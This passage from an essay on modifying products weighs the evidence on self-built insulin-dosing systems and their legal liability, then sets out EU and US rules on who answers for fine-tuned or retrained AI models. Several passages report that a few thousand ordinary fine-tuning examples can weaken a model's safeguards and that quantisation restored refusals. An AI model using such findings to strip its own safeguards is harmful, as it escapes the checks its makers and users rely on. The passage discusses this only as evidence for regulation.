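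Neither trial compared AndroidAPS with a commercial automated system. The trials show that this kind of automation works and that volunteers could write a good version of it. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a patient assembles a system alone from online instructions, because the CREATE researchers chose the hardware and modified the software.

### Loop outside the clinic

Lum and colleagues followed new Loop users for up to six months. The users set up the system themselves, with no help from the researchers. The study enrolled 799 people in 2019 and analysed data from 558, aged 1 to 71. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and time below 54 mg/dL, which was already very short, fell slightly.

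Thirty-five people (6%) had 51 severe lows between them, meaning they were too impaired to treat themselves. Five of these events involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 to Loop, and it wasn't among those five. The rate was 18.7 events per 100 people per year, down from a rate of 181 in the three months before the study. Such a large fall is hard to believe entirely, because people reported the earlier events from memory and the later ones in reply to weekly messages. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems. Lum and colleagues suggest that the frequent questions may have caught more events, and that their participants may have started with a higher risk.

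The dropout rate is also uncertain. Fifteen people (3%) confirmed that they had stopped using Loop, and another 62 stopped sending data, so the rate among those analysed was between 3% and 14%. But the researchers had already excluded 241 people, 93% of them because they had provided little or no data. Some of these may never have started Loop, and others may have given up quickly, so the dropout rate among everyone who intended to use it could be much higher.

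*Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes* (Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues, 2025), a smaller British study covering a longer period, collected clinic records on 81 adults for an average of 1.7 years after they began using open-source systems. Their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, and severe lows did not become more frequent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement the software caused.

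### Skilled users and everyone else

The people in Lum's study were not typical patients. About 86% of those who gave their education (or their parents') had at least a bachelor's degree, and 70% of those who gave their income lived in households with $100,000 a year or more. The participants' average HbA1c was 6.8% before they started using Loop, already below the common goal of 7%. Loop also helped participants with lower incomes, but only 33 had household incomes below $50,000, and they too had chosen to find and build the system.

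In Herzog and colleagues' survey of 1,054 people in Germany, about half said they would trust a self-built insulin-dosing system enough to use it, while more than 85% would trust a commercial one. Existing users complained most often about complexity.

Comparisons with commercial systems depend heavily on who uses each one. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study of 68 people in which users of self-built systems spent 78.5% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 68.2% for users of the commercial Medtronic 670G. Patients were not randomly assigned to the systems, so those who built their own may already have been better at managing their diabetes.

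Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, studied a group that didn't need the same technical skill. A Canadian clinic, BC Diabetes, built and supported open-source systems for 143 children and teenagers. Hejla and colleagues compared them with 55 who used a commercial system. The table shows average time in range, with the number of patients who had data in brackets:

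| Time since start | Open-source system | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 61.4% (134) | 58.6% (50) |
| 3 months | 63.7% (131) | 65.7% (49) |
| 12 months | 63.1% (40) | 62.0% (43) |
| 18 months | 62.1% (30) | 61.9% (33) |

One person in each group had a severe low. The study supports the view that the two kinds of system perform similarly, but the improvement in both was far smaller than in the trials. Teenagers often find diabetes hard to manage, which may explain some of the difference. An algorithm that adds three hours a day in range for a motivated adult may add much less for a 14-year-old who forgets to enter lunch. The study also excluded anyone who had used their system for less than six months, so it provides little evidence about early dropouts, and most of the open-source group had no data by the end.

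### Who answers for an overdose

Suppose an update to AndroidAPS contains an error, and a patient who installs it receives too much insulin overnight. A volunteer introduced the error, the patient chose to install the update, a company made the pump and a doctor prescribed the supplies. In *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021) analysed how British law would treat each of them. No court had decided such a case, so they reasoned from existing principles.

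The patient carries much of the legal risk. By building the system, they may have voluntarily accepted the danger, and even if a court found someone else liable, it might reduce the compensation because the patient was careless. This is fair if the patient entered a wrong setting or ignored an alarm, but less fair if the fault was hidden in code that few patients could have checked.

It is harder to say whether the volunteers who write the software are accountable. Product liability applies to producers, and Dickson and colleagues mention an argument, made about 3D bioprinting, that only the producer of the finished product can be liable. The developers publish code and instructions, but each patient builds the working app, so it is unclear whether the product is the code or the finished system. The many contributors around the world would also make it difficult to identify one producer.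 No court had yet decided whether these developers owe users a duty of care. Even if nobody can sue, a volunteer who publishes dosing code has a moral responsibility to test it, warn people about known faults and correct them quickly.

A pump maker is normally liable for damage from a defective pump, whether or not it was careless. The maker would argue that it never intended the pump to be used with patients' own dosing software, and its warnings might protect it. However, some makers knowingly leave their pumps' communications open, and a court could regard that as a defect. That ruling would be unfortunate, because closing the connection would push patients back towards older pumps with worse security.

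Many doctors overestimate their legal risk. Dickson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a doctor would be negligent for discussing or even recommending a self-built system, provided the doctor explains the important risks and is honest about the limits of their knowledge. A doctor could be liable for giving wrong technical advice that the patient relies on, or for harm that results from withholding supplies from an existing pump user just because the patient plans to automate the pump. Parents who build a system for a child have to justify it as in the child's best interests, since the child does not voluntarily accept any of the risk.

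A German legal opinion from 2018, summarised by Oliver and colleagues, was much stricter. It concluded that patients may build a system for themselves, but anyone who builds one and passes it on to another patient can be prosecuted and is responsible for it as a product. It also said that professionals who train patients to use such a system may become legally responsible as its operators, and should clearly distance themselves from it. Under that opinion, a German clinic that did what BC Diabetes did would have taken a serious legal risk, although professional support probably makes these systems safer.

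Medical opinion has since become more supportive. Wilkinson and de Bock cite a survey that found only 9% of healthcare providers would raise the subject with patients, though 47% would consider using such a system if they had type 1 diabetes. Hejla and colleagues report that the American and European diabetes associations now recommend supporting patients who choose one.

### The pharmacist who refused

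A Canadian case shows what can happen when a professional tries to avoid liability. Elezzabi (2025), in *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns*, interviewed a patient who was accepted into a public pump programme at 23, after four years on the waiting list. About a week after starting on the pump, the patient took an insulin prescription to a pharmacist they had known since childhood and mentioned their plan to automate the pump, which their endocrinologist supported.

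The pharmacist refused to supply the insulin, citing liability, and asked for a new prescription to confirm that the doctor approved. According to the patient, the pharmacist also put a note in their file and contacted their diabetes clinic. The patient got a new prescription from a family doctor, went back a few days later and said they would not be using the software. By then the only insulin they had left was in the pump.

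Elezzabi heard only the patient's account, because contacting the pharmacist would have revealed who the patient was. The pharmacist may have had a reasonable question about the prescription, but a call to the endocrinologist could have answered it. The patient needed insulin with or without the software, so leaving them short of it created a more immediate danger than the one the refusal was meant to prevent.

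It also failed to stop the patient, who now hides the system from pharmacists. A pharmacist who doesn't know about it can't ask whether the patient has a backup plan or connect an unexplained episode of low blood sugar with a recent software update. Elezzabi recommends that pharmacists learn the basics and never deny insulin because of the software, though they needn't advise on its settings. It seems right for the patient to be accountable for choosing the software and the pharmacist for supplying insulin safely and without interruption.

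### From a warning to a cleared product

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against diabetes devices that it had not authorised, including self-built dosing systems. It had received one report of a serious event, in which an unauthorised dosing system gave a patient an insulin overdose that needed medical attention. The error may have started before the software calculated the dose. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) explains that the patient was also using an unauthorised device that converted an approved sensor's signal to glucose values with its own algorithm. If such a device reports a value that is too high, even dosing software that works correctly will deliver too much insulin.

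One report is little evidence of how often this happened. Oliver and colleagues wrote later that year that users had undoubtedly had severe lows, but that nobody had set up a system to record them. The FDA invited reports through its general adverse-event service, but a patient who had built an unauthorised device might well have hesitated to report a problem to the agency that had just warned against such devices.

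By then Tidepool, a non-profit with roots in the patient community, was already trying to get a version of Loop approved, a project it had taken on in 2018. Its head, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the volunteers' source code into its existing quality management system for regulated products. RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689* records that the FDA received the application in December 2020 and cleared it on 23 January 2023. Part of the evidence came from the observational study of people already using the community's version, the same project that produced Lum's results. At least one of the study's authors worked for Tidepool, so Tidepool was partly assessing its own future product, but the FDA could review the data.

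ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) reports that the cleared app, Tidepool Loop, is available only on prescription, for people aged 6 and over. The app has a fixed method for preventing excessive doses, according to Innolitics's copy of the clearance summary. It assumes that insulin acts for six hours. For the first three hours, its safety threshold is the lowest glucose value that the patient has chosen to allow. The threshold then rises to the middle of the target range by the sixth hour. With a limit of 80 mg/dL and a target range of 100 to 120, it would stay at 80 for three hours and then rise to 110. A forecast that dips to 85 after two hours is acceptable, but one that is still at 85 after six hours means that the dose was too large.

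Patients could not use the app immediately after its clearance because no pump was authorised to work with an outside controller, MedTech Dive noted. Medtronic stopped developing a compatible pump, and Insulet focused on its own automated system, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Both companies had commercial reasons to prefer their own products, and the app's clearance gave Tidepool no power over them. The first pump to run the algorithm commercially was Sequel Med Tech's twiist, which the FDA cleared in 2024. It is now on sale across the US, as HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide* reports. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a new trial that may lead to its approval for type 2 diabetes as well.

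A twiist user who receives a wrong dose can complain to Sequel, which must investigate and report serious injuries to the FDA. Several organisations contributed to the product, but Sequel has taken responsibility for the whole system. The clearance for twiist doesn't cover the community's own Loop, whose users remain responsible for building and updating it.

### Conditions that other AI repairs lack

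Patients improved these systems partly by sharing records. A glucose sensor produces nearly 300 readings a day, and community software stores them alongside the doses, so a developer can see what an algorithm did and how glucose changed afterward. The records have gaps because OpenAPS's voluntary collection covers only the times when the system is running. But they are much better than anything available to people who rebuild GPT-4o, who understandably keep their conversations private. Perplexity also did not release the training data for R1 1776.

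Good documentation is less unusual. Loop's new users managed with community guides and help, and the people who repaired Phi-4 also explained their changes well enough for others to check. But a patient has to understand the basic settings before the system will work properly, while anyone can download a retrained model and use it without reading the documentation.

Conservative limits are harder to copy in products that give advice, because a fixed rule can cap a dose or a steering angle but can't block bad advice. Insulin software also has a better fallback than openpilot, whose only fallback is the driver. If the phone loses its connection, the pump can return to its scheduled basal rate, a treatment patients used for years before automation.

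The person who repairs an insulin system usually bears the consequences. Lewis and many other developers wrote software for their own diabetes or a relative's, so they had strong reason to be careful. A parent bears the consequences less directly, because the child takes the risk. Even when patients write software for themselves, a severe low in blood sugar while driving can endanger other road users. Someone who retrains a model for thousands of strangers bears almost none of the consequences.

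Users who bear the risk of running their own software also need a reliable way to notice harm. A patient with a wrong setting can see the effect on a glucose graph within hours. Someone who rebuilds GPT-4o for private use bears most of the risk of a bad conversation, but has no equivalent of the glucose sensor to reveal the harm.

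## European law on who answers for a modified AI product

The German legal opinion on insulin systems treated patients who build a system for themselves very differently from anyone who builds one for somebody else. Two European Union laws from 2024 make a similar distinction for AI products in general. The AI Act requires companies to test, document and monitor certain AI products, and regulators enforce it. The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation. The two laws use different tests for when a modified product counts as a new one, so a repairer can have duties under only one of them.

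### Modified high-risk systems

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the person or company that develops an AI system and releases it under its own name. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or triages emergency patients. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and check that the system complies with the Act before releasing it.

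Article 25 transfers those duties to anyone else who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original compliance check and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says anyone planning a change should first work out what kind of system they have, because duties shift only for high-risk systems and for significantly changed general-purpose models.

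If a hospital fine-tunes a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must cooperate and supply the information and technical access the hospital needs, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects a maker that never wanted its product in an emergency room, but it also means that one sentence in the maker's terms can leave the hospital without that help.

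The Act's duties for professional users don't apply to people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency requirements, as deepfake generators are. A volunteer who gave away the hospital's triage tool could not rely on this exemption.

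Neither openpilot nor the community's insulin software fits well into these rules. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval law. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so insulin software that follows formulas written by programmers may not count as AI.

The high-risk duties also haven't started. They were due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). A transparency rule for synthetic pictures, sound, video and text applies earlier. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to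 comply.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

General-purpose models, such as the language models in most of these cases, have their own rules, which already apply. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

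Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't address who has these duties after somebody modifies a model. The European Commission (2025) filled the gap with guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

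Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because many makers keep it secret. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The 10^23 figure comes from its rough test for whether a model is general-purpose.

It also matters who makes the change. When Microsoft corrected Phi-4's settings, Phi-4 remained the same model under the guidelines, which treat everything the original provider does to a model as part of one life cycle. But Microsoft was an outside modifier when it retrained DeepSeek's R1. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that view, OpenAI might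 count as the modifier of a GPT-4o copy that a customer fine-tuned on its platform.

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

Providers of open-source models have even fewer duties. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires large companies to ask for separate permission. The exemption never covers models with systemic risk.

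Commentators and the Commission describe the one-third threshold slightly differently. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, treats it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment, so someone who makes a small but drastic change could still become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the threshold. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", which supports the blog's reading, but the FAQ suggests that the Commission has little interest in pursuing anyone below it. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

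### A fine-tune 500,000 times below the line

For a typical large language model, the guidelines accept this approximation of the training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

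6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The one-third line is therefore at 2.4 × 10^23. Now suppose that a volunteer fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of perhaps 75 long novels:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

To become a provider, the volunteer would need to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as much training as they did. The threshold depends only on the amount of text because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out.

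If nobody outside the company could estimate the original compute, the threshold would fall to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That is a seventh of the previous threshold but still about 70,000 times what the volunteer used. It is odd that the rule would be stricter when the original compute is unknown, but this makes little difference here.

The companies that retrained R1 were also far below the threshold. If each training example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through Perplexity's 40,000 examples would have used 400 million tokens, and one pass through Microsoft's 460,000 would have used 4.6 billion. Makers of large models train them on trillions. The threshold therefore exempts almost everyone who modifies a model. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet it, and calls the rule forward-looking.

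### Whether compute tracks risk

The Commission has a reasonable case for its threshold as a rule about paperwork, since someone who adds little data has little to disclose about it. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the number of parameters. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. They adapt other people's, so a low threshold would have placed a maker's duties on many companies that had changed a model very little.

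Training compute is a much less convincing measure of danger. In the experiments on harmless fine-tuning, a few thousand ordinary examples were enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Quantisation involves no training, so compressing Perplexity's model counts as no change by this measure, even though the model's political refusals came back. Hacker and Holweg describe another such case in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. A company causes a serious fault without changing any of a model's weights, by connecting the model to outdated maintenance manuals, and the model's advice then endangers workers.

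One reason the Commission gives for moving systemic-risk duties to a modifier whose changes exceed the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such large changes will do. By the same reasoning, the original provider should deal with the changes it can foresee, including small fine-tunes that weaken safeguards. The high threshold is therefore defensible if original providers have to test how well their safeguards survive foreseeable changes, but much harder to defend otherwise.

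The fixed figures are also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback threshold for people who modify the largest models.

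The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. A volunteer with a fine-tuned recipe model faces very little risk of action by the AI Office.

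### Strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and imposes strict liability, which means an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law. If a country is late, injured people there will mostly have to rely on its older rules, because a directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until it becomes part of national law.

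The new rules cover products that first reach the market on or after 9 December. As published in 2024, they covered only products released after that date, while the old rules covered those released before it, so a product released on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing one digit.

Software is now clearly a product, whether it runs on the owner's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, including the contents of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". The directive therefore doesn't cover most output repair. For example, a mistranslated joke in Segagaga isn't a defective product, even if the model that translated it is part of one. comma.ai could hardly present openpilot as mere source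 code, because the company sells a device to run it. The directive doesn't mention model weights, so a court may have to decide whether a file of weights alone is software.

Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Someone who loses a job because of a retrained model's biased assessment has to rely on other laws.

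A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the version of the law that the European Union (2024) adopted, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for predictable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A company that advertised hands-free driving in Europe would therefore find it difficult to blame a crash entirely on the driver's inattention.

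The directive also makes complicated cases easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of the technology's complexity, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and don't have to explain how the AI works. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then dispute who should pay. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, but it helps only if the directive covers at least one of the parties involved.

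### Repairers who become manufacturers

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. Courts look first to EU or national safety rules to decide what counts as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the level of risk.

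This test depends on risk, not compute. Courts probably shouldn't borrow the AI Act's one-third compute threshold, because the Commission's FAQ limits the guidelines to that Act. If they did, hardly any fine-tuner would ever be liable as a manufacturer. A company that spends an afternoon fine-tuning a medical model and makes it more dangerous could therefore count as a manufacturer, even though it used far too little compute to count as a model provider under the AI Act.

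Under the condition about foreseen changes, a maker that thinks more carefully about modification may, oddly, make it easier for the modifier to avoid this kind of liability. If the maker's risk assessment predicts that customers will fine-tune its model and that this may weaken the safeguards, a fine-tuner could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore wasn't substantial.

The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open-source licence expressly permits modification. On a literal reading, Microsoft has consented to every fine-tune of Phi-4 and could be liable for defects that others add. A court would probably reject that reading, because the directive's introduction says a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by not forbidding it. But an open-source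 licence gives express permission, so the question is open until a court decides.

A modifier who counts as a manufacturer isn't liable if it can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence should work well for system repair. For example, a developer who changed only openpilot's display could use the code's history to show that a braking fault was somewhere else. The defence could be nearly useless for fine-tuned models, because training can shift weights throughout the model and may leave no part unaffected. If the original model gives the same dangerous answer, that shows the error isn't new, but it doesn't quite show that the modification left the relevant part unaffected.

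### Missing updates, free software and waivers

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied one and didn't may be liable for the resulting damage.

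This rule fits a hosted model or a connected device better than a downloaded file. Mistral could correct a faulty setting in its own repository but not in the copies on other people's computers. The directive excuses a manufacturer when the owner fails to install an update, and an owner who carelessly skipped it may get less compensation. A security hole, such as the one in the old Medtronic pumps, can also make a product defective.

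The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop and supply outside a commercial activity. Supplying software is commercial if the developer charges for it, or requires personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Publishing it on an open repository is not in itself commercial. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software.

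A business can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, so a waiver like just4o.chat's would not protect it from a claim under the directive. Businesses can still divide the cost between themselves to some extent. For example, a small software company may agree with the manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it.

### A private repair, a free release and a paid service

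The table shows how both laws would apply to the same fine-tuned model if it were released in 2027, stayed well below the one-third threshold, and had an ordinary use that isn't high-risk.

| Repair | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A man fine-tunes the model for his own use | No duties | No strict liability |
| A volunteer publishes it free, with an open-source licence | No duties as a model provider | No strict liability |
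| A company charges for access to it | No duties as a model provider, but possible duties for the system built around it | Strict liability for defects |

The directive doesn't affect ordinary claims under national law, so if the man in the first row publishes or acts on something the model produced and carelessly injures somebody, that person can still sue him. They would have to prove he was careless, though, because they can't bring the easier claim against him that requires no such proof.

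The volunteer's position depends on what counts as "commercial" activity. This can include supplying a product free of charge, as when a company gives products away in a sponsorship campaign. Perplexity released R1 1776 for free, but it is a business and the release promoted its brand. Unsloth's free repairs advertise its software. Both companies would have a weaker claim to the exclusion than a hobbyist with no product to sell.

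The directive's introduction also treats making products for a publicly funded service as commercial activity. A European hospital that assembled open-source insulin systems for its patients, as the Canadian clinic did, could therefore count as the systems' manufacturer, while the volunteers who wrote the code would not. That would give patients someone to claim compensation from, but it could also make hospitals unwilling to help.

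The paid service has the clearest responsibility. If it gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user and anyone else injured by the defect can claim compensation without proving carelessness. The company running the service might also share liability with the maker of the original model if that model was defective. Services that already sell GPT-4o are a partial exception. They reached the market before 9 December 2026, so they will probably stay under the old rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

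The biggest gap appears when a volunteer's repair injures a bystander. If a crash like the one in Louisiana happened in a European country after the new rules take effect, and a change by FrogPilot's developers caused it, the directive wouldn't cover their work as long as they supplied it non-commercially. comma.ai could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The victims' families would have to claim from the driver, whose compulsory insurance would normally pay. Language models have no such compulsory insurance. The directive allows, but doesn't require, countries to compensate victims who can't find anyone liable.

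Making volunteers strictly liable would be the wrong way to close this gap. It would discourage them from fixing products for free, and most victims would collect little from a hobbyist anyway. Insurance or a compensation fund would serve both volunteers and victims better.

### False statements in Google's AI Overviews

Strict liability for products doesn't cover damage to a reputation, but courts can use other laws. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the short machine-written answers above the ordinary search results, associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* reports that the model had confused the publishers with shady firms, and that none of the linked sources contained the connections. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop and went to court after an inadequate response.

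On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat the claims in its AI overviews. PPC Land (2026) reports that each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. German law had protected search engines for years because they only point to other people's pages. According to The Decoder (2026), the court held Google directly liable because the overview was its own content, and rejected the argument that readers can check the sources themselves. According to PPC Land, the court argued that the overviews use their own words and contained claims that no source had made, and that treating them like search results would leave the victims without a remedy.

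In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The decision is only a temporary order from a regional court, and ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal. ASIS also notes that the court denied the overviews free speech protection because an algorithm produced them.

The Munich ruling is useful for repaired products because it starts from who publishes the answer rather than who trained the model. If a news site ran a volunteer's fine-tune and published its summaries as site content, the site would be the obvious defendant because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and published the results. But the court relied partly on Google alone having influence over the overviews, whereas the news site's model would also reflect choices by its original maker and the volunteer. A court could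 still hold the site responsible for what it publishes, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the victim could also sue the maker or the volunteer.

### Three places to put the duties

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for modified models in general. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, for example by requiring them to test for dangerous new abilities and report incidents. They could instead make the original developers guard against harmful modifications. Or they could pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about negligence.

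Regulating modifiers puts the duty on whoever made the change, but there are many modifiers in many countries, and some know too little about the original model to find the risks. Original developers are fewer and richer, but they can't predict every modification, and they might respond to regulation by restricting modification too much. A regulator that could act only against them might also be powerless when their precautions failed. Guidance is inexpensive and flexible, but careless people can ignore it.

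Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance for both developers and modifiers, and include modification risks in any regulation of the original developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That seems the right order, since it mostly leaves hobbyists alone and asks more of the companies that know the most. The main danger is over-restriction, because a maker that had to answer for every modification might stop publishing weights. Without published weights, nobody outside the companies could have fixed Phi-4's stop token or removed the political refusals from R1. A narrower duty to test safeguards against common kinds of fine-tuning before release, and to publish the results, would avoid much of this because makers would not have to guarantee what strangers do later.

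Hacker and Holweg focus more on distinguishing substantial modifications from trivial ones. They would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the change creates or worsens, and an established engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. These checks would catch a small fine-tune for a dangerous purpose, which the one-third compute threshold misses. Their results would be less predictable, because two honest people may assess the same model and reach different conclusions, whereas anyone can calculate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The person who makes the change also has an incentive to find no risks.

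Hacker and Holweg also want the two laws to match, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Businesses would like the simplicity, but whether injured people would benefit depends on which test both laws used. Applying the Commission's one-third threshold to both would free nearly every fine-tuner from liability as a modifier. Hacker and Holweg's own test would extend a provider's duties to many more companies, although they propose simpler compliance for smaller ones.

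Hacker and Holweg's most practical idea is to divide the testing between the original developer, who would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier, who would test the changed version in the setting where people will use it. If somebody keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give it the same input that produced a harmful answer. If the base model's answer is harmless, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification or to how somebody used the model.

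That inference is useful but not always fair. A base model may have safeguards that are just strong enough to make it behave well, then lose them after a harmless fine-tune that its maker could have predicted. Under the comparison, the modifier would be blamed for a weakness the maker left. It would be better to include other fine-tunes of the same base model. If most of them fail in the same way, the maker has a problem to fix, but if only one fails, the problem is probably its modifier's to fix.

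Such comparisons need a record of which models came from which, and Hacker and Holweg propose a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Large companies could easily enter their models. Volunteers' models would be harder to include, but model-sharing sites could supply much of the information automatically from the base-model field that many copies already have.

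## American law on modified products, waivers and the right to repair

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's two laws. When a changed product injures someone, state law mostly determines who pays, and judges developed much of that law in cases about machines, tools and cars. An injured person can usually claim for negligence or under strict product liability, but strict liability normally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products. A volunteer who gives away a patch therefore mainly risks a negligence claim.

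### A meat grinder without its guard

In 1993 Luis Liriano, 17, caught his hand in a meat grinder a week after he started work in the meat department of a New York grocery shop. Hobart had sold the machine in 1961 with a guard over the opening, but someone had removed the guard while the shop owned the machine. Nobody had taught Liriano how to use the grinder.

New York law already protected Hobart from part of his claim. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The maker knew that this customer altered its machines, but the state's highest court held that a maker doesn't have to design a machine that nobody can tamper with. Under the ruling, a maker is not liable for a design defect when a later, substantial alteration to a safe product causes the injury.

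In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), the same court decided that the maker may still have to warn people. Hobart had learned that many shops removed the guards, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, a year after it made the one in this case. A warning is much cheaper than a tamper-proof design, so the court saw no reason to excuse a missing warning because somebody else had removed the guard. A jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the shop. A second jury then assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano.

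Other states give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the change. Under California's standard jury instructions, a modification clears the maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The modification then counts as the sole cause of the harm. Louisiana's statute can hold the maker liable for defects that result from an alteration the maker should have anticipated. North Carolina's statute protects the maker when somebody else's alteration caused the harm, unless the maker consented to it or gave instructions for it.

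When several people are at fault, the jury usually divides the responsibility in percentages, but the injured person may not receive all the money. Suppose a jury values a user's injury at $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to a model's maker, 50% to a volunteer who modified it and 30% to the user, who ignored a warning. The user's share reduces the award to $700,000. If the volunteer has no money, the user gets $200,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In a state where the user can collect the full award from either defendant, the maker pays $700,000 and can try to recover $500,000 from the volunteer. Many states mix the two rules, and in most of them a user who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing.

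### Safety training as a guard

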